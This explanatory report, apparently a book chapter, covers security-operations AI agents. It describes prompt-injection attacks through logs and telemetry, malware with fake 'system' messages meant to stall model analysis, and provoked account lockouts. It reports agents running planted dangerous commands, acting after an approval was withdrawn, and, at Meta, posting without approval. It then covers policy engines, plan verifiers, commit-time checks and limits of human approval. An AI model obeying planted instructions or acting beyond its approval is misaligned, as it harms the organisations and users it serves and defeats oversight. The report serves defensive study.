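Researchers attacked three test applications (a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking site), each with two agent designs and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker tried to make the agent add an untrusted software source, return to a version with known flaws or loosen a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times. In 90% of the 180 trials, the agent proposed the repair the attacker wanted. A separate model judged the outcomes, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 they checked by hand.

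The applications had no real fault. The attacker's own failed requests set off the alert that started the agent and also supplied the wrong answer it gave. The attack also worked in 11 of 15 trials in which the agent ran on a schedule, without an alert.

GPT-4.1 accepted the false repair less often than GPT-4o (84% of trials against 96%), but even the most resistant pairing of agent and model did so 82% of the time. Ten stock prompt injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, failed in every trial against one of the easiest targets. The agent recognized 54% of these attempts as malicious and ignored most of the others. A model that resists an obvious command may therefore still accept a suggestion that fits its task.

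Agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent added the web server's exact, correct version, which was not in the attacker's text. A human reviewer would have seen the invented cause next to a true detail that outsiders should not know.

Pasquini and colleagues also propose a defense, AIOpsShield, which replaces the parts of telemetry that outsiders can write with neutral labels such as "User#12". When they repeated the attacks with this defense, none succeeded. The defense reduced the agent's performance on genuine faults only slightly. In 36 runs, the agent succeeded in 17 with the defense and 18 without it.

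For the defense to work, someone has to identify the fields that outsiders can write to before the agent is deployed. The defense also assumes that user-written text contributes little to a diagnosis. That is reasonable when the agent is diagnosing a broken server, but a security agent investigating phishing has to read the email. The labels also don't change the number of events, so 300 staged sign-in failures would still look like 300 real ones. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work against agents in security operations centers, but they did not test it there.

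### Overlooked intrusions

An intruder may want the agent to do nothing. In June 2026, *macOS.Gaslight*, by the security company SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, described real Mac malware containing 38 fake "system" messages written to make a language model stop or refuse its analysis. The researchers attribute the malware with high confidence to a North Korea-aligned group. Paganini (2026), in an article also titled *macOS.Gaslight*, quotes their view that the messages should make an agent "doubt its own session".

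The malware is evidence that attackers now plan for such agents, but it does not show that the messages work. Their effect would also depend on what the surrounding software does when the model stops before finishing the analysis. The attacker gains only a delay if the software sends the file to an analyst, but the malware gets through if the software treats the unanalyzed file as harmless.

An intruder who avoids setting off an alert may escape an agent investigating the machine without planting any text for it to read. *SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 models the disk contents and security alerts of ten compromised machines. The models reliably found problems that the alerts pointed to but struggled to find intrusions that had raised no alert, and none fully investigated and repaired even one machine.

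### Provoked lockouts

An attacker can also try to provoke the agent into cutting off its own organization's users or machines. Koutidis and colleagues list this among an attacker's goals and call the result a self-inflicted denial of service.

If an agent suspends accounts that appear to be under attack, an outsider can disrupt the company by making accounts look that way. He needs only a list of usernames and some failed sign-ins, because the agent already has the authority to suspend accounts. The faster the agent works and the more accounts it may suspend, the more damage he can do. He might also get the administrators on duty suspended before an intrusion, so that nobody can respond.

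*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measured how readily agents take containment actions. Four models each handled 40 simulated incidents, with tools to isolate machines, block internet domains and reset accounts, while another program carried the attack forward. Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often acted against harmless targets as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took at least one wrong containment action in 45% of incidents and GPT-5.2 in 82.5%. Depending on the model, agents took 46% to 62% of their containment actions without first checking trusted evidence about the target.

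Every incident included planted instructions, and Barnes had no comparison set without them, so the experiment cannot show how many of the wrong actions the instructions caused. The wrong actions may mostly reflect a general readiness to act. That would still help an attacker, because it takes little to provoke an agent that contains harmless machines on thin evidence.

Attackers could trick security systems into locking out legitimate users before language models existed. Many systems lock an account after a fixed number of wrong passwords, so anyone who knows an employee's username can lock that employee out. A firewall that blocks the source of suspicious traffic may block a customer if an attacker can forge the customer's address. Administrators often tolerate such rules because they can predict the harm, since each rule triggers one known action, which can expire after a few minutes.

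An agent may be harder to provoke with crude methods than a password-lockout rule. The rule only counts wrong passwords, whereas an agent might notice that they all came from one address and followed an alphabetical list of staff. But an attacker can also influence an agent with words and, if successful, can get it to take any action its tools permit. In work by Pasquini and colleagues, an attacker got agents to propose adding an untrusted source of software as a repair, which a lockout rule could not be made to do.

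### How well newer models resist

One argument for delegation is that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old and better models will resist attacks. *AgentDyn* (2026), a test of defenses for agents in general, gives this some support. Attacks written by hand for its scenarios succeeded in 2.1% of cases against GPT-5-mini, 3.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6% against GPT-5.1. The paper warns that attacks are less developed than defenses, so stronger attacks might raise these rates.

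Shah's *LogJack* is closer to security work. Shah hid commands in realistic cloud logs, often disguised as official repair instructions, and asked eight models to investigate problems and fix them. He tested each model five times on each of 32 planted texts. The test software intercepted every command before it could do harm. He also repeated the test with ten harmless logs, five times each, to measure how often the models chose dangerous commands without an attack.

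| Model | Ran the planted command exactly | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
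| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command, but in about a fifth of trials it ran some other dangerous command, which it never did on the harmless logs. The planted text probably influenced it without controlling it. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs, so much of its total may be unrelated to the attack. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching patterns that he had not validated, so the two right-hand columns are less certain than the first.

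Noticing an attack did not always prevent a dangerous action. Sonnet flagged the planted text in 72% of trials but still ran dangerous commands in 19%. In another case, Gemini removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and ran the rest, which changed a live setting. When Shah told the models to report their findings without fixing anything, every model ran the planted command in fewer than 2% of trials except Llama, which still ran it in 30%.

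Barnes's results are less reassuring than *AgentDyn*'s. Planted instructions that fitted the incident affected the agents' actions 15% to 25% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the rate was 20%, compared with 3.0% in *AgentDyn*. The two tests count attack success differently, since Barnes counted any action that used a name found only in the planted text. But a security agent has legitimate reasons to block domains and isolate machines, so a planted instruction to do so may stand out less than it would in other work. A single resistance figure measured on other tasks may therefore mislead someone buying a security agent. All three tests date from the first months of 2026, and later models may do better.

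### What a low rate means against repeated attempts

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*AgentDyn* reports a 2.1% attack success rate for GPT-5-mini, which gives an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once in 33 attempts. No attack on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 160 trials, but Shah's confidence interval includes true rates of up to 2.3%. At that rate, an attacker would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. To keep the risk of any success over 1,000 attempts below 1%, a model would have to fail no more than about once in 100,000 attempts. Testers would need roughly 300,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident of that.

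Real attempts are not independent. GPT-4o resisted one obvious text in all five of Shah's runs and obeyed one disguised text in all five. An attacker may therefore gain little by repeating a text that has failed, and would do better to vary it. A text that works may keep working, including against other companies that use the same model.

A failed prompt injection can expose the attacker. When Pasquini and colleagues' agent recognized a stock injection as hostile, it proposed countermeasures. An outsider typing into a public login form has little to lose from such a response, but an intruder who already controls a finance employee's mailbox could lose that access.

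An agent that resists injection can still act on false evidence, and none of these rates measures how often a model accepts a forged ticket. A better model may notice that the ticket contradicts the employee's calendar, but not if the thief has changed the calendar too. An agent that disregarded every such ticket would lock out employees who really are travelling. To tell forged tickets from real ones, someone has to contact the employee through a channel the thief does not control, such as a phone number recorded before the sign-in.

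## Checks outside the model

To guard against wrong actions, whatever their cause, a security team can put separate software between the model and the systems it would change. The model can then only request actions, and the software allows or refuses each request by rules the model cannot alter.

This division is half a century older than language-model agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a user or program to access a file, device or other object. Every access must go through the monitor, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely.

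A general-purpose command tool can violate the first requirement, and an agent that can edit its own policy file violates the second. Using another language model to check the agent's requests fails the requirement of complete testing, because that model's answers vary and nobody can list all its possible inputs. Researchers have therefore built several kinds of check from ordinary code.

### Closed lists of actions

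The simplest check limits what the model can ask for. Koutidis and colleagues built this check into software that collects alerts from a company's machines and responds to them. Their model picks one of six actions and supplies an argument, such as the internet address to block, but it can't write commands. The actions are to block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user or run a script from a prepared template.

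Suppose hundreds of failed logins from 198.51.100.7 trigger an alert, and the model returns "block IP" with that address. The management server confirms that the action is on the list and that the argument is formatted as an IP address. It inserts the address into a prepared firewall command, then scans the result for programs outside a permitted set and for characters that could start a second command. If it finds none, it sends the command to the machine. If planted text had led the model to add a file-deleting command after the address, the format check would have rejected the request. But it would accept the address of the company's own gateway, unless someone had excluded it.

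The researchers tested the system on 54 alerts from three staged attacks, and the model issued 41 action requests. In the password-guessing attack, it correctly issued 36 requests to block the attacker's address. In another attack, it issued a request to kill a process but gave the wrong target, in a form that the argument check would reject. In the third, an intruder was using a valid account and the right response was to disable the user, but the model issued four requests to block the intruder's address and none to disable the user.

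Koutidis and colleagues count those four requests as contained because blocking an address is on the list of permitted actions. But an intruder with a working password can sign in from another address, so the block would have left him in control of the account. The test also ran in a mode that held every action for manual approval, so no command reached a machine. The experiment therefore does not show the checks stopping a command in live use.

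The same system has a filter that screens the text going into and out of the model. It raised the share of hostile texts detected from 25% to 94.5% and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. The hostile texts were harmful requests from public collections, pasted into log entries, and may not resemble an instruction to close an alert. The filter is itself a language model and raised the median response time from 0.3 to 14 seconds. The closed list serves as a backstop for attacks the filter misses.

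*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) gives each agent a written contract. A short data file, the manifest, lists the actions the agent may request, the fields its report must contain and the number of searches it may run. In one trial, a detection rule flagged a web server, and an agent using GPT-5.2 searched the server's network records. It found routine monitoring traffic to port 9200 on an outside machine. It also found that a process called "splunkd", the name of a genuine monitoring program, kept contacting port 8888 on the same machine.

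The agent reported port 8888 as the attacker's control channel and requested a network block. The software confirmed that the report had the required fields and that the manifest allowed the action, then blocked only that port. Blocking the whole address would also have cut off the monitoring.

The researchers ran 18 trials of one simulated ransomware attack with three models. Thirteen ended in a correct block, 26 to 76 seconds after the agent received its first prompt. In four others, the software rejected the agent's answer because it lacked a report in the required format, and in one the agent did not confirm an attack. The attacker infected seven machines and stole four files in each of those five trials. One agent whose answer was rejected had written eight reports during its investigation but left the report out of its final answer. Software can safely reject a malformed answer when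 doing nothing is safe, but rejecting one during an intrusion helps the attacker.

Every trial contained an attack, so the results do not measure the rate of wrongful blocks. Barbieri and colleagues also designed a check that an action's target appears in the records the agent has read. This check would catch an invented address. All 13 blocks passed when they applied it afterwards, but the running system does not yet enforce it.

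### A policy engine for each call

A policy engine can also check what led up to a call. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives a sample rule for a banking agent's "send money" tool. The agent must declare an approved purpose, such as paying a bill, and must already have permission to check the balance. Its trust score, which drops whenever the engine refuses one of its requests, must be at least 0.8. The recipient's name or account number must not come only from untrusted text.

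Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the agent reads a transaction record containing planted instructions to send money to an attacker. The model requests that transfer and declares its purpose as "pay bill". That purpose is on the list, and the agent holds the balance permission. But the engine has recorded where each value came from, and it refuses the call because the attacker's account number has appeared only in a field that the policy marks as untrusted. If the transfer had been to the payee the user named, the engine would have issued a signed token valid for one call within 30 seconds, and a gateway would have verified the token and passed the call on.

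An attacker could exploit the trust score. By default an agent starts at 0.8, and each refusal multiplies its score by 0.7. One refused transfer leaves it at 0.56, too low for the sample rule, and it would need 79 normal calls to recover. The attacker gets no money, but his text has stopped the agent from paying the real bill. An intruder might use the same method to stop a security agent from suspending accounts. In the researchers' tests, however, agents completed most of their users' tasks even under attack.

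Those tests used two public collections of tasks with planted instructions.

| Tasks and model | Attacks that succeeded, no engine | With engine | User tasks completed under attack, no engine | With engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0.0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0.0% | 73.0% | 65.4% |

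The conditions favored the engine. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the AgentDojo policies after reading the benchmark's list of user tasks, but a company cannot list its incidents in advance. Both sets of attacks also predate the engine, so they were not designed to get around it. Some attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o used an argument the policy did not protect or a field it had not labeled. Others aimed only to change the agent's written reply, which a check on tool calls does not cover.

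Tracing the source of a value works well for payments because the user names the payee. Nobody tells a security agent which account to suspend, so it takes the name from alerts and logs. A policy could trust only the account name that detection software puts in an alert, but an attacker who sets off an alert on a colleague's account would still get that name into the trusted field.

### Verifying a whole response plan

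Some mistakes appear only across several actions. Restoring an infected machine from a backup is sensible, but it can destroy evidence that nobody has yet copied. Barbieri, de Meneses and colleagues (2026), in *SOCpilot*, tested a verifier that checks an entire response plan before an analyst reads it. They used 200 closed incidents from the security operations center of one unnamed financial-sector organization. About three-quarters involved malware or suspicious activity.

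A plan could include any of five actions: collecting forensic evidence, isolating a machine, resetting administrator credentials, blocking an outside address and restoring a machine. The verifier applied four rules. A plan had to isolate the machine if the logs showed a particular sign of remote control, and it had to collect evidence before any restoration. Isolation and restoration each needed an approval in the case file.

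Suppose a model proposes a plan whose only step is to restore the machine. The verifier finds no step for collecting evidence, so it adds one before the restoration. It then finds no approval for the restoration and removes that step. The analyst receives a record of both changes and a plan whose only step is to collect evidence.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each wrote two plans per incident, one with the rules in the prompt and one without, 800 in total. The researchers translated the actions human analysts had recorded for the same incidents into the same five categories, then compared them with the plans.

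| Source of the plan | Plans that broke a rule | Proposed actions that analysts also took, before the check | After the check | Analysts' actions that the plan included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, rules not in prompt | 36% | 83% | 95% | 76% |
| Claude, rules in prompt | 87% | 67% | 93% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, rules not in prompt | 54% | 81% | 98% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2, rules in prompt | 47% | 81% | 97% | 74% |
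| Human analysts | 0% | – | – | – |

Putting the rules in the prompt made GPT-5.2 slightly more compliant and Claude much less compliant. Three reruns gave almost the same overall rates, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The output format may be part of the reason, because the models had to return a bare list of actions and could not write "restore the machine once someone approves". Reading a rule about restoration may have prompted Claude to include the step and leave the approval to the analyst, although the researchers did not test this. A team cannot rely on a model to follow a rule just because the prompt includes it.

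The verifier removed 466 actions that lacked a required approval, 431 of them restorations and 35 isolations. No plan lost an action that the analysts had taken, but removing restorations could not have caused such a loss, because the analysts' records contained none. The same is probably true of the isolations, since the models proposed isolation 35 times where the analysts had not recorded it, and the verifier removed the same number. The result shows that the verifier left the analysts' steps in place, but not that the steps it removed were bad ideas.

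The analysts' perfect score is also partly due to the method. Barbieri and colleagues had no approval logs, so they inferred approval from the kind of task an analyst had recorded. They acknowledge that some removed actions may have been acceptable in a context their data do not show.

Only the two approval rules ever applied to the incidents in the main experiment. The rules on required steps and correct order are the main reason to check a whole plan rather than single calls. They worked in separate checks with a larger set of rules.

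The most common omission was a reset of administrator credentials, which the analysts had carried out but the model's plan left out in 515 comparisons. No rule required a reset, so the verifier did not add one, and an intruder who had stolen those credentials could have kept using them.

The researchers also tried a version that keeps unapproved actions and flags them for a human decision. Analysts have more suggestions to review, but this version suits urgent containment better because they can't approve a step the software has already deleted.

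### A fresh check at the moment of execution

A plan can pass every check and become invalid before the agent carries it out. Suppose an analyst approves suspending the finance employee's account at 2:20 a.m., and the agent reads the approval at 2:21. At 2:24 the employee answers her phone and confirms that she is abroad, so the analyst withdraws the approval. At 2:25 the agent sends its request. The account is unchanged and the action is on the permitted list, so a check of only those two facts lets the suspension through.

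Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization, in which the service that makes a change looks for a complete, current justification at the moment the change takes effect. A justification has up to five parts:

- an approval that is still in force
- the facts the approval relied on, such as the version of a record
- the completion of any earlier steps
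- an exact match between the request and the approved action
- a permitted route for carrying it out

In the example, the identity service would look up the approval immediately before suspending the account, find that the analyst had withdrawn it, and refuse.

All the parts must belong to the same justification. If J stands for a justification, the correct test is

∃J ∀part: valid(J, part)

which means that there is one justification whose every part is valid. A careless programmer might write

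∀part ∃J: valid(J, part)

which means that each part is valid in some justification, though not necessarily the same one. Suppose one manager approves a change to version 7 of a ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and a second manager approves the change to that version but later withdraws the approval. The careless test takes the live approval from the first justification and the current version number from the second, and allows a change to version 8 that nobody now approves.

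The check and the change must also form one indivisible step. Otherwise, a change could go through even if someone withdrew the approval after the check. In a test with 12 authorized and 12 unauthorized changes, rechecking the resource in a separate step just before the change let nine unauthorized changes through. Running a full check as part of the change blocked all 12 unauthorized changes and allowed all 12 authorized ones.

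Checking an approval and changing an account in one indivisible step is harder when separate services hold the approvals and the accounts. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use permit. If the analyst withdraws the approval after the permit is issued, the agent can still use the permit until it expires. A shorter lifetime reduces the time in which this can happen, but legitimate actions may then fail when the network is slow.

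Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories for three agent products in which an approval did not cover what the agent then did. In 12, the approval had never covered the action, for example because the product showed the user one command and ran another. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of a script. Thirteen of the 17 concern one product, OpenClaw, so they do not show how common the problem is.

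Models often fail to notice on their own when an approval is withdrawn or a relevant fact changes. In 36 runs per model, someone withdrew an approval or changed a relevant fact midway through the task. When the models weren't told, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorized change in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When they were told, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 run and Sonnet in none. When they instead had a tool for looking up the current status, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 2 runs and Sonnet in 22. Sonnet used the tool in only 12 of its runs.

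A further test used two real bugs from a software project's history. Three models fixed the bugs and tried to publish to the live system after someone had revoked their permission without notice. All 12 publications went through when there was no approval check, and none did when there was one. In 11 of the 12 runs with the check, the agent followed its instructions and published instead to a test environment for which it had separate permission.

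Most of the other tasks were artificial and ran on services built for the study. The protected services and the scoring applied the same rule, so the absence of unauthorized changes there confirms that the code worked, but not that the rule was adequate. Checking added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds. The guarantee explicitly excludes any fact that the policy's authors left out.

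### Permitted actions taken for the wrong reason

Suppose instead that the finance employee really is travelling and nobody reaches her by phone. She set up the forwarding rule herself to send invoices to an outside accountant. The agent concludes that a thief has her credentials and requests a suspension.

| Check | What the software tests | Result for the innocent employee |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list | "Disable user" is on the list and the account name has a valid form | Passes |
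| Policy engine | The name comes from a trusted alert that is still open | Passes |
| Plan verifier | The plan includes the required steps, in order, with any approval the rules demand | Passes once someone approves |
| Commit-time authorization | The approval is still in force and covers this account | Passes |

A legitimate user can lose access even when the agent has broken no rule. In the earlier base-rate example, an agent locked out about 100 legitimate users a day, and every one of those lockout requests could pass the checks outside the model. Barbieri and colleagues acknowledge in *PocketAgents* that a safe tool call can still be the wrong defensive action.

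More detailed rules are of limited help. If a fixed rule could reliably tell a thief from a traveller, the company could put it in a playbook and would not need a model for the decision. The evidence is too varied for such rules, which is why the company uses an agent and also why a fixed rule cannot reliably check the agent's conclusion.

Defenders of external checks can reply that verifying evidence is often easier than interpreting it. Software can confirm that the forwarding rule exists before allowing a suspension, but that check would not prevent the error here, because the rule is real and the agent has misread it.

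A policy can also require a fact that the agent cannot supply by reasoning. For example, it might allow a suspension to last more than an hour only if a staff member has reached the employee on a phone number recorded before the sign-in. The decision then rests on better evidence, but the employee may still be locked out for an hour, and if the employee doesn't answer, a thief may get back in when the suspension expires.

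Limits on how often an agent can act reduce the harm from wrong decisions but don't detect them. Koutidis and colleagues cap the number of actions in each cycle and make the system wait before repeating an action on the same target. With a cap of five account suspensions an hour, an outsider who stages failed sign-ins on 300 accounts could get only five people locked out in the first hour. The same cap would prevent the agent from protecting more than five accounts in that hour if a thief really had stolen 300 passwords.

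None of the four evaluations measured how often innocent users lose access. Koutidis and colleagues staged attacks, *PocketAgents* included no harmless activity, and *SOCpilot* compared plans with rules and analysts' records rather than with what had happened. AGENTCAP's tests included harmless tasks but no security incidents. The research supports the claim that such software can keep an agent within written limits, but gives almost no evidence on how many of the agent's decisions within those limits are right.

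### When a model writes the rules

An outside check also depends on the quality of its policy, and people have started to use language models to write policies. Companies state most of their access requirements in plain language, and a model can turn a sentence into code in seconds. If the model leaves out a condition, the policy engine will enforce the wrong rule.

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, September 2026) measured such omissions. The two Apple researchers gave Claude 372 plain-language access requirements to translate into Rego, the language of a widely used policy engine. In the baseline, which used one short prompt per requirement, Claude returned code for only 77 requirements, and 15.3% of all 372 ended in a policy that passed every automatic test.

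Some of the policies that looked complete allowed too much. A policy for a sentence such as "patients may view their own records" needs a condition that the record belongs to the person asking. Without it, any patient can view anyone's record. Sixty percent of the baseline policies that needed an ownership condition lacked it. Of those that needed a status condition, such as one limiting access to pending orders, 44% lacked it. Only three of the eight policies meant to forbid something contained an active rule against it.

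The researchers then built a longer process in which the model first breaks each sentence into parts, such as who may do what to which object, and then writes the code from those parts. Ordinary software compiles and tests the result. It also searches the original sentence for phrases such as "their own" or "pending". If the code lacks a matching condition, the software returns an error and prompts the model for a correction, up to three times. The process produced correct policies for 50.3% of the requirements. It left out no ownership or status conditions and got seven of the eight prohibitions right.

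The percentages for missing conditions rest on very few cases. Only five policies needed an ownership condition and nine needed a status condition, so the baseline's percentages represent three and four omissions respectively. With no omissions in five cases, the true rate could be as high as 45%, and with none in nine, it could be as high as 28% (both at 95% confidence). The software also looked for much the same thing that the researchers counted, so a score of zero is unsurprising. It would not detect a missing condition of another kind, such as "during business hours".

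"Correct" has a limited meaning here too, because the process generated its test cases from the same breakdown of the sentence that it used to write the code. If the model misread the sentence, the policy and its tests could contain the same mistake, and the policy would still pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy recognize this risk and suggest having a different model or a person write the tests.

A security team could easily run into this problem with a requirement such as "the agent may suspend an account while it has an open high-risk alert". If the model drops the condition after "while", the agent is allowed to suspend any account at any time. Ordinary requests would still succeed, so the team might not notice the error until an attacker steered the agent into suspending an administrator whose account had no alert.

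Model-written rules can also be too strict. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared their hand-written policies with Progent, a system in which the model writes a policy at the start of each task. With GPT-4o and no attack, agents completed 68% of tasks under Progent's policies and 78% under the hand-written ones, because the generated rules often blocked legitimate values that the model had not accounted for. The hand-written policies had an advantage in this comparison because their writers knew the benchmark's tasks.

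Mellafe Zuvic's standard, that nothing in a policy may come from a model's output even indirectly, would prohibit using a model to write policies either in advance or during a task. That is too strict for policies drafted in advance. A model that drafts a rule from the company's own documents has not yet read anything an intruder wrote, and staff can inspect the rule before it takes effect. They can't do so when a policy is generated during a task. People also make mistakes in policies. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's analysis software found two contradictory conditions in a hand-written policy, which meant that no agent could ever use the tool for deleting customers.

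A reviewer who only reads the generated code may miss an omitted condition, because the remaining code can look complete. Test requests written from the original sentence are more likely to reveal the omission. For the suspension rule, one test request should be to suspend an account with no open alert, which the policy engine should refuse.

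## Human approval and its limits

Software outside the model can confirm that an agent is allowed to suspend a finance employee's account, but it can't determine whether a thief is using the account. Many organizations and some laws leave that judgment to a person, who must approve the action first. Approval helps only if the person is likely to notice when the agent is wrong.

### What makes approval a real check

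Suppose that at 2:20 a.m. the agent sends the analyst on duty a request to approve the suspension. Her answer is a real check if she has the evidence, competence and time to judge the request, and the power to refuse it.

The approver needs to be able to open the sign-in logs and the forwarding rule herself, because the agent's summary may contain an invented fact and the agent's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision. She also needs to see the exact action she is approving, which some of the products in Santos-Grueiro's security advisories did not show.

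A reviewer is competent if she could have handled the case without the agent. She might need to know, for example, that an outside accountant receives the finance department's invoices. She has enough time if she can call the employee and wait for an answer while other requests queue up.

A human approver's power to refuse an agent's action depends partly on the software, which must hold the action until she answers, and partly on her employer. If her manager would blame her for an intrusion that followed a refusal, but never for an unnecessary suspension, she will tend to approve everything.

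An analyst can approve each action or supervise the agent as it runs. If she approves each action, the agent can't act without her, but her workload grows with every request. She also sees the actions one at a time, so a harmful sequence of ordinary-looking steps may get past her. If she supervises, she lets the agent act, follows the whole investigation and steps in when something looks wrong. She has to notice an error before it does damage, and she needs a way to stop the agent.

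Some people oversee agents more closely for some tasks than for others. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually runs three or four coding agents at once and checks on them when he needs to. But when an agent reviews a colleague's code for him, he reads each review before it goes out.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, argued that engineers automate a task because people do it unreliably, then ask a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research in which even motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happened.

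Skills also fade without practice. Operators of automated systems take over only when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal work, but they no longer do the normal work that kept them in practice. Similarly, an analyst who no longer investigates routine sign-ins may lose her sense of what they look like.

Later researchers studied automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on models that audit software, summarizes this work and distinguishes two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as a recommendation to suspend an innocent employee, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of studies in aviation, medicine and the military, cited in *When Helpfulness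 Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to attend to.

### An experiment with phishing reports

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured how a security agent's verdicts affect analysts. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. He asked 167 outside security analysts to each judge whether 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious were malicious. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short justification, with the flagged emails first. The remaining 59 got the emails in the same order but did not know an agent was involved.

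The agent had classified all the original emails correctly, so Bono introduced errors. Each analyst's queue contained one harmless email with a "malicious" verdict and one malicious email with a "not malicious" verdict. The justifications for these false verdicts did not obviously conflict with the emails. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 got the justification from a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

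| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict and gave the same answer | Control analysts who gave the same answer unaided |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |

Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict were almost three times as likely to miss the attack. For "malicious" verdicts, the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. Analysts who saw the verdicts spent about 50% more time on each malicious email, so they were probably not just approving what the agent had flagged.

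Some of the deference was reasonable. Bono had told the analysts that about 95% of the "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which was true of their queue. Analysts who saw that verdict on 20 emails classified about 17 of them correctly on average, compared with about 13 for the control group. Their overall accuracy improved even though they missed more attacks.

Bono concludes that analysts gain little from reviewing emails the agent has cleared. If they read only the flagged emails, they find up to 6.5 times as many malicious ones per minute, mostly because the queue is shorter. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails, they find about three times as many per minute.

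The study's figures suggest that having analysts read the emails the agent cleared still has some value. If the agent flags 80% of malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, they find 70% of the total. If they also read the cleared emails, with the agent's misleading verdicts in view, they catch 54% of the malicious emails it missed, which raises the total to 81%. They would have to read 25 emails instead of 5.

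Whether it is worthwhile for people to review the alerts an agent closes depends on how many attacks the agent misses. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a model closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it a real attack. A team that used such an agent and never reviewed closed alerts would miss roughly a third to a half of the alerts showing real attacks.

### Approval fatigue

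Bono's analysts had one short queue, but an agent that asks permission for every action can produce requests all day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

If an agent makes r requests an hour and a proper review takes m minutes, the team needs r × m / 60 people who do nothing else. At 40 requests an hour and 3 minutes per review, that is two people. A lone analyst could keep up only by spending 90 seconds on each request, half the time a proper review takes, and never taking a break. Three minutes is a modest allowance, since Bono's control group took a little over two minutes per email.

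Identity decisions can take longer. In the earlier base-rate example, an agent proposed locking about 110 accounts a day. If an analyst needed 10 minutes to phone each user, the calls would take about 18 hours a day. An attacker could add to the load by staging failed sign-ins on 300 accounts. Reviewing the resulting requests at 3 minutes each would take 15 hours, and a rushed analyst might approve one that helped the attacker.

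Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic had earlier reported 93%, which Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites as evidence that human approval is not working as designed. However, most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

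Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent on a coding task. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode, an automated classifier that checks each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers refused only six of the commands it let through, so requiring both checks would have raised the share stopped to just 89.6%.

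The testers had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than an administrator whose mistake could shut down her company's network. Anthropic also published the results to justify making auto mode the default, and it did not report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in this experiment. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

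### Wrong advice at Meta

An organization can avoid permission prompts by limiting the agent to advice and having employees make every change. In March 2026, a Meta engineer asked an in-house agent to analyze a technical question another employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, The Information reported, citing internal messages and an incident report. The agent should have shown the answer only to the engineer, according to The Verge, as quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*.

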